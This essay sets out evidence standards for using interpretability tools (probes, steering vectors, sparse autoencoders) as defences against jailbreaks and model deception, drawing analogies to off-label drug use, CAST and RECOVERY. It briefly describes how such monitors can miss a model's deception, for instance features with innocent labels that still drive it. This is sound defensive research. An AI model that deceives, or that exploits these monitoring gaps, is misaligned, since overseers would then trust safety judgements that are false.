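# Evidence Standards for Repurposing Interpretability Tools as AI Safety Interventions

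## What is being reused and why it needs new evidence

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network, not only its outputs. Researchers have built tools that read, alter or break down the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Many of these tools were built for general study, but developers now also use them against specific safety problems, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), requests for help with hacking, or deception by the model itself. Repurposing means using a tool built for another purpose, or for no particular purpose, against such a problem.

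There is no agreed standard for how much evidence such a tool needs before people rely on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the lack of widely accepted benchmarks as an open problem. Meanwhile, the claims are becoming more practical. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple and ETH Zurich, concludes that off-the-shelf sparse autoencoders "can be repurposed as practical jailbreak defenses". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a few active features out of many thousands. The SAEs in this paper came from public collections and had been trained for general interpretability, not to defend against jailbreaks.

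If the operator of a chat service wanted to act on that sentence, the evidence needed first would depend on what these tools compute.

### Activations and the three tools

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, often thousands long. These numbers are called activations, and *h* is the list for one token at one layer. The examples below show the arithmetic with lists of two or three numbers.

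A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property of the text, for instance whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack. (OpenAI's term is "activation classifier".) The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

The logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, which the system compares with a threshold. For example, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, which the logistic function turns into 0.69. The probe flags the text at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.9. For a whole prompt, the linear probe averages over all the tokens before this last step.

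Researchers set the weights by running the model on prompts labelled harmful or harmless and adjusting w and b until the scores separate the two groups. Any other difference between the groups, such as length or topic, can also affect the weights. Probes are attractive mainly because they add little computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only addition is the probe's own small calculation (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

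**Steering** changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The usual method adds a steering vector v, scaled by a steering strength α:

h' = h + αv

A common way to compute v is to average the activations over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples of the unwanted behaviour. If the average is (1, 2, 0) when a model refuses and (0, 1, 1) when it complies, then v = (1, 1, −1). Steering the activation h = (0.5, 0, 2) towards refusal with α = 1 gives (1.5, 1, 1). With α = 6 it gives (6.5, 6, −4), which may be far outside the range that later layers normally receive. The effect of steering therefore depends on its strength, much as a drug's effect depends on its dose. The formula also doesn't confine the effect to refusal, and Barez and colleagues warn that a single intervention can disturb several features at once.

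An **SAE** has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list z, one entry per feature, and a rule f sets most of the entries to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from what is left:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned constants, and ĥ is the reconstruction. As a toy example, let h = (2.6, 4.3), let the constants be zero, and let the SAE have four features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.6, 0.8) and D = (−0.8, 0.6). The dot products of h with these directions are 2.6, 4.3, 5.0 and 0.5. If the rule keeps only the largest entry, then z = (0, 0, 5, 0), and the decoder returns 5 × C = (3, 4). The squared error is 0.25 and the squared length of h is 25.25, so one feature recovers about 99% of the activation's squared length.

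This SAE lost exactly the part that lay along D. If D were the direction that separates jailbreaks from innocent requests, the SAE would score very well but be useless against jailbreaks.

Real SAEs are far larger (the smallest in the Apple paper has about 65,000 features), and they are trained only to keep reconstruction error small and few features active. After training, people look at the texts that activate a feature to work out what it seems to mean. They can also use the feature for steering. Raising feature C by 2 before decoding adds (1.2, 1.6) to the activation, just as in the steering formula. Assogba and colleagues show that, for fixed settings, their whole defence reduces to adding one precomputed vector. Their SAE helps to choose the vector but doesn't need to run once the service is live.

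### Three uses and how they fail

The same tool can do quite different jobs, and the harm from a bad tool depends on the job more than on the tool.

One job is detection, in which a probe or an SAE feature scores traffic and a high score triggers an action such as a refusal, a check by a larger model, or a human review. A detector can miss harmful cases, which lowers its recall (the share of harmful cases it flags), or flag harmless ones, which raises its false positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags). In cybersecurity, it is hard to reduce one error without increasing the other, because an attacker's prompt looks much like a defender's and somewhat like everyday programming. Detectors also suffer from distribution shift, a difference between the data a tool was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on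 short prompts did not generalize to long ones.

Unlike detection, steering changes what the model does. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then gives way when the patient says it is probably stress. A steering vector could make the assistant stick to its advice. If the vector does not work, the assistant still gives way and the patient stays at home. If it works too broadly, the assistant may also refuse to change its answer when the patient corrects a real mistake. The intended change is the target effect; any other change in behaviour or service is a side effect. Side effects matter more in steering than in detection because a detector does not affect a conversation until it flags something, while a steering vector that is always on affects every reply to every user. A vector that has stopped working also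 produces no error message, so the failure can go unnoticed.

The remaining use is to inform a safety judgement about the model itself, as when a developer searches for signs of deception, finds none, and counts that in favour of release. The danger is false confidence. In a hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, a safety team examines the 1,000 SAE features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds nothing that drives deception, and declares the model safer, while features with innocent-sounding descriptions continue to contribute to deception. Examining every feature would not remove the risk, because an SAE is a stand-in for the model, and a mechanism missing from the SAE may still exist in the model, as direction D did in the toy case. The survey accepts probes for triage before further analysis but lists "evaluating alignment or safety" on the strength of probing results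 as an inappropriate use. That seems right, if only because a mistaken all-clear can lead a developer to drop the precautions that would have exposed the mistake.

### What the usual checks measure

Researchers mostly test general-purpose tools against general-purpose goals. Earlier researchers judged SAEs mainly by reconstruction error and by how readable their individual features were, according to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). The standard check for probes is accuracy on research datasets.

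Reconstruction is the easiest to measure. Besides the raw error, researchers report "loss recovered", which measures how well the model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Suppose the model's prediction loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when researchers blank out the activation, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction. Loss recovered is then (2.4 − 10)/(2.0 − 10) = 0.95. This figure is an average over the text the researchers chose, so if jailbreaks are rare in that text, an SAE could reconstruct them badly with little effect on the score. *SAEBench* (2025), the standard suite of SAE tests, treats the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as "necessary but not sufficient".

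An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately even when they contain little useful information. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) compared SAEs on two trained image models with SAEs on an untrained network with random weights. Reconstruction quality, where 1 is perfect, was 0.65 to 0.94 for the trained models and 0.59 to 0.92 for the random network. On an anatomy classification task, where 0.5 is guessing, the best SAEs on the trained models kept more than 90% of an original score of about 0.91, while the random network's features scored only 0.61 to 0.65. The size of the effect may differ in language models, but the same reasoning applies.

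A readable label is only weak evidence that a feature will steer a model well, even if the label, such as "requests for explosives", may seem to be just what a safety team wants. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models. They ranked the SAEs by how well a language model could predict from a feature's description when the feature would fire, and again by how well the features steered. The rank correlation was about 0.30, which means that the more readable of two randomly chosen SAEs is also the better one for steering about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. When the team kept only the features with the strongest effect on the model's output, the correlation fell to about zero.

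A feature's label can also mislead people who use the feature as a detector. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short", because a more specific feature activates instead. A feature labelled "explosives" could similarly miss some text about explosives, and nobody could tell this from the label.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are hard to evaluate partly because nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers rely on proxies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these proxies and found that two should not be used at all. At some settings, scores on those two proxies fell as the SAE received more training.

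Accuracy on research datasets comes closest to a test of usefulness, but it supports less than it appears to. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, separates three increasingly strong claims: that a probe can read a property from data like its training data, that the same probe still works when the inputs change, and that the model uses the signal. Ordinary test accuracy supports only the first. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured the gap between reading a signal and finding what drives behaviour, using a probe for true and false statements. Switching off SAE features chosen for both their alignment with the probe's weights and how active they were flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as switching off those chosen for alignment alone.

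Not every use needs the strongest claim. A misuse detector can rely on a signal that the model doesn't use, provided the signal still identifies misuse in real traffic. Steering requires a causal effect. Concluding that a model is free of problems requires more evidence than either, because it is a claim about what is absent.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes built from SAE features on 113 datasets, with tasks such as spotting front-page headlines or happy tweets. The probes gave no consistent gain over simple methods, and they often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training data, for instance by being in another language. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, then tried a real safety task, recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. They reported that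 SAEs did worse than plain linear probes, and the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

Researchers disagree about how much this result counts against SAEs. Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might give no advantage on such a task, so the experiment is weak evidence about SAEs in particular. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, replied that a tool justified on practical grounds should help with tasks people care about, and that detecting harmful intent is one of them. Nanda's point is the one that matters to an operator, but it can count in favor of SAEs as well as against them. SAEs lost to a simpler method at detecting harmful intent, but in the Apple paper they beat a simpler method at steering models away from jailbreaks. An operator could not have safely predicted either result from the other, let alone from a reconstruction score.

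### What the operator would need to see

The sentence from the Apple paper therefore has to be supported by tests of the defence itself, not by the quality of the SAEs, and those tests have to match the operator's case. An SAE is trained on one layer of one model, and a tool fitted to one training checkpoint tends to work less well on another, so the operator needs results for the exact model version in service and at the steering strength it will use. For the defences to be "practical", harmless users must still get good answers at that strength. For them to be "defenses", someone who knows about the steering should have tried to defeat it, since a fixed list of known jailbreaks does not adapt to it. The operator also needs a comparison with cheaper existing options, such as a filter or a better system prompt, and a way to notice if the effect fades after launch.

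Doctors face a similar problem when they prescribe a drug off-label, that is, for a condition, dose or patient group that its approval does not cover. Medicine has had much longer to work out which of the old evidence still applies.

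## How medicine judges an old drug for a new use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for specific uses after the maker shows that the benefits outweigh the risks in each. A doctor can prescribe the drug for other uses on their own judgement, which is called off-label prescribing, or a company can ask the FDA to approve a new use by submitting more evidence. Drug repurposing, in the formal sense, means getting that approval, which takes far more evidence than off-label prescribing.

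### Off-label prescribing

According to FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, a page for patients, a prescription can be off-label just because the dose or form differs from what was approved, such as two tablets a day instead of one or a liquid instead of a capsule. By the same standard, an operator who runs a steering vector at double the strength researchers tested is using it off-label, even if it is still used against jailbreaks.

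In the US, a doctor may prescribe an approved drug to any patient for any purpose without anyone's permission, as *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* explains. The Supreme Court has called this "an accepted and necessary corollary" of the FDA regulating products without directly interfering in medical practice. In the EU, off-label prescribing is mainly a matter for national law and professional rules.

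Doctors often prescribe a drug off-label because they have no better choice. Some diseases have no approved treatment, and some patients have tried every approved treatment without success. Researchers have historically kept children and pregnant women out of trials, so many drugs aren't approved for them. But doctors don't always wait for experience with a drug to build up before using it off-label. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites research in which off-label uses made up as much as 43% of a new drug's prescriptions within six months of approval.

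The manufacturer has much less freedom than the doctor. US law forbids a company to distribute a drug for a use the FDA has not approved, and the company's promotional claims can serve as evidence that it intends that use. FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) explains that evidence for one use "provides no guarantee of the effectiveness or safety of additional uses". Patients can suffer side effects with no benefit to outweigh them. They can also lose time on an ineffective drug when an effective one was available, and the FDA notes that this harm can't be fully repaired afterwards. This delay is easy to overlook with AI tools, where an operator that installs an ineffective steering defence may put off installing an effective filter.

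The same guidance describes when a company may send doctors studies of an unapproved use without the FDA treating that alone as proof of a new intended use. The studies must be scientifically sound, which includes stating the hypothesis in advance and accounting for bias. Statistical rigour is "generally necessary, but not sufficient". A company should not send a study whose flaws make it unreliable, even if it fully discloses them. Randomised double-blind trials rank highest, but observational studies can qualify. The FDA issued the final guidance in January 2025, but in March 2026 it still listed it as "not for current implementation" pending the White House budget office's decision on its paperwork requirements.

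The Apple paper on jailbreak defences resembles a journal article about an off-label use. A professional can weigh it and act on it, but no independent body has reviewed and approved the use.

### How well the evidence supports off-label use

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley and colleagues, 2006) produced the most familiar estimate of off-label prescribing, using a 2001 survey of US doctors. According to *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing*, which reports the study's figures, 21% of prescriptions were off-label, and 73% of those lacked scientific evidence. That means about 15% of all prescriptions for the drugs studied were both off-label and lacking scientific evidence. Off-label use has not faded since. A more recent US study, *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, put it at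 25% of prescription uses, even with a broad definition of an approved use.

That study also linked off-label and contraindicated use to worse health and more medical care. The link proves little by itself, because people in poor health are more likely to have run out of approved options. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale et al., 2016) offers a more useful comparison, separating off-label uses with strong evidence from those without it among adults in primary care in Quebec. Patients had adverse events more often when they took a drug off-label without strong evidence than when they took one for an approved use. Off-label uses with strong evidence showed no clear increase over approved uses.

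In *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a small Italian study, doctors at a children's hospital followed 230 patients with 534 prescriptions. Adverse reactions followed off-label and on-label prescriptions at about the same rate: 22 of 169 (13.0%) and 49 of 365 (13.4%). But the odds of a reaction were about six times as high for children on two off-label drugs and fifteen times as high for those on three, though the plausible range for the last estimate is about 3 to 87. Children who need three off-label drugs are probably sicker to begin with, so the drugs may not explain the whole increase.

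These studies suggest that the evidence for a drug's use matters more than whether its label covers that use. The same should hold for interpretability tools. If someone has tested an SAE well for a new use, an operator has no reason to distrust it merely because its makers built it for general research.

### Getting a new use approved

In the US, section 505(b)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added by Congress in 1984, lets companies build on existing evidence when they apply for drug approval. This route lies between a full application, in which the company supplies all its own studies, and a generic application, in which it shows that its product matches an existing drug. A company cannot use the generic route to get approval for a new disease, because matching the old drug does not show that the product treats that disease.

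Under 505(b)(2), an application to modify an approved drug, for example to treat a new disease, "need contain only that information needed to support the modification(s)" (regulation reproduced by FindLaw). FDA's *Applications Covered by Section 505(b)(2)* (1999), which is still formally a draft, explains that it is wasteful to run studies to demonstrate what is already known about a drug. A 505(b)(2) application must meet the same standard for approval as a full application and differs only in where its evidence comes from.

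FDA's *Determining Whether to Submit an ANDA or a 505(b)(2) Application* (2019) lets an applicant rely on earlier findings only for the characteristics that the new product shares with the earlier one, such as active ingredient, dosage form, strength and use. The applicant has to build a "bridge" between the products, for instance by comparing how much of each drug reaches the bloodstream and how fast, and has to supply data on any differences between them.

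Suppose a company wants to sell an approved 10 mg arthritis tablet for a lung disease. If the tablet and the dose stay the same, the company can rely on earlier findings about the ingredient, such as its effects on reproduction. It still has to show that the tablet helps people with the lung disease and that the risks are acceptable for them, since they may be older or frailer than arthritis patients. If the lung disease requires 40 mg, the company has to add safety data at that dose, because the findings at 10 mg don't cover it. Published trials can count as evidence, so the company doesn't have to run every study itself. The 1999 draft advises the company to send the FDA a plan before applying. The plan lists the parts of the case that rest on old findings and the bridging studies that will connect those findings to the new product.

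Few companies will pay for this work on a cheap drug whose patents have expired. In 2026 the FDA asked the public to suggest candidates for repurposing, particularly where there is little commercial incentive. It sorted them into drugs that may already have enough evidence for approval, drugs with promising early data from patients, and drugs with promising data only from the laboratory or AI. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Drug Repurposing* (2026) records a public meeting that August where FDA officials discussed the next steps. They proposed that a candidate must have compelling evidence for the new use, the same form and route as the approved product, and a comparable safety profile in the new patients. Brian Fahey of the FDA said that repurposing "is not a shortcut around science". His colleague Mitra Ahadpour described an AI system that scores how closely each generic drug matches each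 disease, and said that a high score only helps researchers choose which matches to investigate.

The European Parliament approved a reform of EU pharmaceutical law on 25 November 2026, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The reform enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of it will apply only from December 2028. According to the Council of the EU, one provision gives a company an extra year of market protection when its medicine is approved for another condition, up to a combined maximum of 11 years. The extra year is worth little for an old drug that already has generic competitors.

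Public interpretability tools have the same incentive gap. Researchers who release an SAE for free gain nothing from testing it against jailbreaks on someone else's service, so the service's operator has to pay for the testing.

### CAST and the danger of surrogate measures

A surrogate measure stands in for the outcome people care about, usually because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. The best-known warning about surrogates comes from heart medicine.

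A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, which can turn into a fatal rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts how doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with a drug would prevent sudden deaths. Flecainide was one such drug. The FDA approved it in 1985 for sustained ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous run of fast heartbeats. Safety data had already linked it to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, this led researchers to start the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987.

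*Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* describes a trial that tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack prevented sudden death. The researchers randomly assigned 1,498 patients to flecainide, a similar drug called encainide, or a placebo. The patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had hearts that pumped out no more than 55% of their blood with each beat. In 1989 an interim analysis found more deaths on the drugs than on the placebo, and the researchers stopped giving them. They went on testing a third drug, moricizine, but later stopped that trial early too because of higher mortality, even though the drugs had suppressed the extra beats as expected.

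A smaller trial of lorcainide, another drug of this kind, shows how researchers can miss such a result. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available for a heart recording had severe arrhythmias (8%), against 13 of 34 on the placebo (38%). By then, 9 of the 48 people who started on lorcainide had died (19%), against 1 of 47 on the placebo (2%). The investigators still concluded that lorcainide was "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent", and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival.

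The recordings made lorcainide look better than it was, partly because they left out everyone who had died or dropped out. They covered 50% of the lorcainide group and 72% of the placebo group.

A steering test can fail in both of these ways. If a team steers against an SAE feature labelled "deception" and then measures how strongly that feature activates, the measurement will fall almost automatically, whether or not the model deceives anyone less often. If the team grades honesty only in answers that still make sense, strong steering that turns the worst answers into gibberish would improve the score by excluding them, just as deaths removed patients from the lorcainide recordings. Measuring the behaviour itself and counting every prompt that entered the test avoids these problems.

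Philosophers of medicine disagree about what to conclude from CAST. Jeremy Howick presents it as proof that statistical evidence should outrank reasoning from mechanisms. Holman replies that the usual account leaves out the drug industry's financial interests, and that the case doesn't give enough reason to prefer one type of evidence over the other. An operator can learn from both. A convincing explanation of what a feature does can't replace outcome data, and those data deserve more trust when the people who collected them have no stake in the tool.

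Doctors may also have applied the results of CAST too broadly. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and other forms of heart disease without relevant data. Eight in ten CAST patients had enrolled soon after their heart attack, and few had received procedures to restore blood flow to the heart. Negative results therefore require as much care to generalize as positive ones, for SAEs as well as for drugs.

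### RECOVERY and two plausible old drugs

In early 2020 doctors had no proven treatment for Covid-19, but they had a long list of old drugs that might help. RECOVERY, a randomised trial in 176 UK National Health Service organisations, compared several of them with usual care. Expert opinion had been more favourable to hydroxychloroquine, which failed, than to dexamethasone, which worked.

Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, had shown activity in the laboratory against the virus that causes COVID-19. Early trials mostly measured viral clearance, or whether the virus had disappeared from patients' swabs, and gave conflicting results. In one randomised trial, 13 of the 15 patients given the drug had cleared the virus after a week, compared with 14 of the 15 who weren't given it. *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* notes that viral clearance didn't always match how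 patients were doing. The FDA still authorised emergency use on 28 March 2020.

Dexamethasone is a steroid that dampens the immune system. That could help COVID-19 patients if the immune response was causing the damage, or harm them if they needed that response to clear the virus. *Review of Pharmacotherapy Trialed for Management of the Coronavirus Disease-19* explains that initial US guidance advised against steroids because of evidence from the related diseases SARS and MERS. In one SARS trial, early steroid treatment had left patients with more virus in their blood.

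RECOVERY assigned 1,561 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care, according to *Current COVID-19 treatments*. For dexamethasone, it assigned 2,104 patients to 6 mg a day for up to ten days and 4,321 to usual care, according to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*. The outcome was death within 28 days. The overall dexamethasone figures below come from *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients*, and the figures by severity from *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19*.

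| Drug and patients | Died on the drug | Died on usual care | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, all patients | 27.0% | 25.0% | +2.0 |
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 22.9% | 25.7% | −2.8 |
| Dexamethasone, on a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% | −12.1 |
| Dexamethasone, no oxygen needed | 17.8% | 14.0% | +3.8 |

The hydroxychloroquine result rules out the large benefit doctors had hoped for in these patients, but it doesn't prove that the drug killed people. The estimated risk of death was 1.09 times that under usual care, with a plausible range from 0.97 to 1.23. Dexamethasone, by contrast, prevented about one death for every 36 patients treated, and about one for every eight treated on a ventilator.

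Dexamethasone's average effect depends on who was in the trial. About 16% of the patients were on a ventilator or a similar machine, 60% were receiving oxygen only, and 24% needed neither. If 10% had been on a ventilator and 90% had needed no oxygen, then taking the rates in the table at face value, the death rate would have changed by 0.1 × (−12.1) + 0.9 × 3.8, an increase of about 2.2 percentage points. The 3.8-point difference may be partly chance, but the same drug at the same dose can look helpful or harmful depending on the mix of patients. Similarly, a chat service receives few attacks and many ordinary requests, so a steering vector that does well on a test set full of jailbreaks could do more harm than good across a day's traffic.

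*The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* tested the drug in people with Covid-like symptoms outside hospital. It found no evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions or deaths, though the trial closed early and was too small to settle the matter. The drug did cut two days from the median time until patients felt recovered. However, this effect was larger in people with no swab result than in those who tested positive, so the drug may simply have eased respiratory illness in general. Tests of a jailbreak defence can mislead in the same way. If steering makes a model more likely to refuse everything, the model will refuse more jailbreaks too, and only a comparison with harmless prompts will show that the effect has little to do with jailbreaks.

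*Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* notes weaknesses in RECOVERY. Doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug, and the control groups had high death rates. Six other randomised trials found no difference in deaths with steroids, and a pooled analysis that did find one relied heavily on RECOVERY. Knowing the treatment is less of a problem when the outcome is death, because it takes little judgement to tell whether a patient has died. RECOVERY was also much larger than most of the other trials, and *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* describes how European regulators relied on it for their positive opinion on dexamethasone.

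Doctors also enrolled the dexamethasone patients quickly, in less than twelve weeks between 19 March and 8 June 2020. They still needed good evidence during the emergency, but they got it sooner.

### How far the comparison holds

The 505(b)(2) rules provide a useful way to sort evidence, though no regulator applies them to AI. The table compares an approved drug with a public SAE that an operator wants to use against jailbreaks. The SAE column is an analogy.

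| Evidence | Approved drug, new disease | Public SAE, new safety use |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the product | Carries over if the ingredient and form are the same | Carries over if the model version and layer are the same |
| Safety for the people it affects | Carries over as far as dose and patients match | Usually none exists |
| Effect on the new problem | Needs trials, new or published | Needs tests, new or published |

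The empty middle row is the largest difference, and it is a reason to set a stricter bar. When a doctor prescribes off-label, the drug has already passed human trials for another use, and doctors know its common side effects. Nobody has reviewed and approved a first use for a public SAE, so the term "off-label" does not strictly apply. Its makers usually have only reconstruction scores and feature descriptions, which makes it closer to a compound with promising laboratory results.

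Bridging is also harder for interpretability tools than for drugs. Human bodies are similar enough that doctors can learn something about patients in one country from a trial in another. But two models can use different internal directions for the same concept, so a steering vector from one may be meaningless in the other. After a model update, an operator could check whether an SAE still reconstructs the new version's activations on real traffic. That would be a reasonable bridge, but it wouldn't show that the tool stops jailbreaks.

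Attackers are another reason for strict standards. Publishing a jailbreak defence can weaken it, because attackers can study it and write prompts that get around it, whereas publishing the RECOVERY results did not make dexamethasone less effective. Antibiotics are a partial exception in medicine, since bacteria evolve resistance, but an attacker can try a new prompt in seconds. Evidence about a defence therefore needs a date and a description of how hard people tried to break it.

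The number of people affected also matters. A doctor prescribes off-label for one patient at a time, can explain the choice, and can stop if the patient gets worse. An operator who switches on a steering vector changes the service for every user at once, and most of them will never know. The case for leaving off-label decisions to individual judgement is much weaker when nobody monitors how each person is affected.

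The RECOVERY trial needed thousands of patients because no one can both take dexamethasone and go without it. A model can be copied, so an operator can send the same prompt to a steered copy and an unsteered one and compare the answers directly. Models often sample their answers at random, so the operator should repeat each prompt several times, but the test still costs little and can take place before any user is exposed. This justifies a higher bar for evidence than in medicine, where the main excuse for weak evidence is that trials are slow, expensive and risky for the people in them.

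Cheap tests don't solve the surrogate problem, though. Drug trials can easily count deaths, but AI developers usually can't see the harm from a successful jailbreak, if there is any. They have to use a measure such as the share of answers that a human or another model judges to be dangerous. This is much closer to the real outcome than a reconstruction score, but it is still a surrogate, and the operator should check the judgements.

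Some differences between AI and medicine favour a lower standard of evidence for AI tools. An operator can turn off a steering vector for everyone within minutes, whereas a patient can't undo a dose already taken. So it is reasonable to try a tool on a small share of traffic with less evidence than a full launch would need, as long as someone is monitoring it. This argument is weaker where the harm is irreversible, as when a detector lets through instructions for a serious attack. Tests on copies of a model also put no patients at risk, so researchers need little justification for starting them.

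Doctors have used dexamethasone for decades, so a trial that takes years can still inform treatment. But if an operator replaces its model every few months, a two-year study of a steering vector would finish long after the vector had gone out of use. Requiring long follow-up on one version therefore makes little sense. The operator should instead have a shorter set of tests to repeat on each new version, and should not assume that the last version's results still hold.

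Waiting can do harm in both fields. Advice against steroids, based on evidence from other diseases, kept an effective drug from some patients until RECOVERY reported. The early authorisation of hydroxychloroquine exposed others to a drug that didn't help them. A quick, well-designed trial was the best response to both mistakes. Such a trial may take only days for an AI tool, so an operator can rarely claim that there was no time to run one.

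Formal repurposing is therefore the better model for a tool that acts on every user, while off-label prescribing better fits a small, closely watched trial. Under 505(b)(2), a company has to name the approved drug it relies on and the new use it seeks approval for. An operator has no earlier approval to name, so it has to begin by writing down the new use.

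## Stating the intended use and setting the bar for evidence

An operator should write down what a tool is for before testing it, because afterwards it is too easy to choose whichever traffic, threshold or steering strength gave the best result. *ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that guide interventions on a model, fixes such choices in advance, including the model, the permitted interventions, the test cases and the penalty for errors. It does so because an internal measurement can be good enough for one decision and useless for another. For example, a probe may rank prompts well enough to fill a reviewer's queue but be too unreliable to block prompts automatically.

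Two published checklists cover part of this task. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, has researchers record what they measured, which alternative explanations remain, and where their claim stops applying. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues) calls for a specific problem, a concrete action, and results that beat ordinary prompting or fine-tuning. Both checklists are meant for researchers and leave out who is harmed when the tool is wrong, so an operator has to add that.

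### An example for a jailbreak defence

The statement below describes a steering defence like the one in the Apple paper. The service and all the numbers are invented, and no standard prescribes this form.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Problem | Users get usable instructions for making explosives by means of jailbreak prompts |
| Model and version | Release 3.1 of the chat model, with the system prompt now in service |
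| Traffic | Text chats in English and Spanish, up to 20,000 tokens; 1 million prompts a day, about 200 of them jailbreak attempts. Excludes images and coding agents |
| Tool and settings | One steering vector, chosen with a public SAE, added at layer 20 to every token at strength 4 |
| Action | Alters every reply, with no further check |
| Expected target effect | Successful attempts fall from 20% to 5% |
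| Largest acceptable side effect | Wrong refusals of harmless prompts rise by 0.5 percentage points |
| Who pays for a missed attack | People the attacker goes on to hurt, most of whom have never used the service |
| Who pays for a wrong refusal | Ordinary users, especially chemistry students and safety officers |
| Simpler alternative | A stricter system prompt, expected to cut successful attempts to 10% and add 0.1 points of wrong refusals |
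| Valid until | The model, system prompt, layer or strength changes |

The stricter system prompt would cut successful attacks from 40 a day to 20, and the steering vector would cut them to 10. The prompt would add about 1,000 wrong refusals a day and the vector about 5,000. Choosing the vector over the prompt would therefore stop 10 more attacks a day but add about 4,000 more wrong refusals, or 400 for each extra attack stopped. That may be justified if the attacks seek help with explosives, but it would be absurd if they seek rude poems. Testing can't determine how bad each error is, so the operator should decide that before it has a favourable result to defend.

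Users can complain or leave when a chatbot wrongly refuses them, but the victims of a missed attack probably won't know that a chatbot was involved. An operator that tunes its defence by counting complaints will therefore gradually let more attacks through.

### What each kind of evidence can support

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals. In their example, if the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, refusal can be read from that layer. If altering the activations changes how often the model refuses, the alteration has an effect under the conditions tested, though it may not work against new jailbreaks. Neither result shows that a different activation would have stopped one particular jailbreak, which is what an investigator would want to know after an incident.

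Operators are most likely to go wrong when they move from reading a property of a model to altering it. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this step on Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout their training. Probes could read the chosen properties almost perfectly from the earliest copy tested, at all six model sizes. Xun then steered the models along each probe's direction and compared the results with steering along random directions of the same length. The probe's direction did no better or worse than chance in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, made the answers worse in four, and improved them in one. The experiment used the simplest kind of steering, at one layer, on models of at most 12 billion parameters, so other methods may do better. It still rules out treating probe accuracy as evidence that steering will work.

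A probe can read information that a language model is no longer using, partly because of the model's architecture. Each layer adds its results to a running total that later layers receive, so information can stay in the activations long after the model last used it. *Representational Evidence*, part of an online guide to validating interpretability claims, uses the term "decodability fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that a model uses information because a probe can read it.

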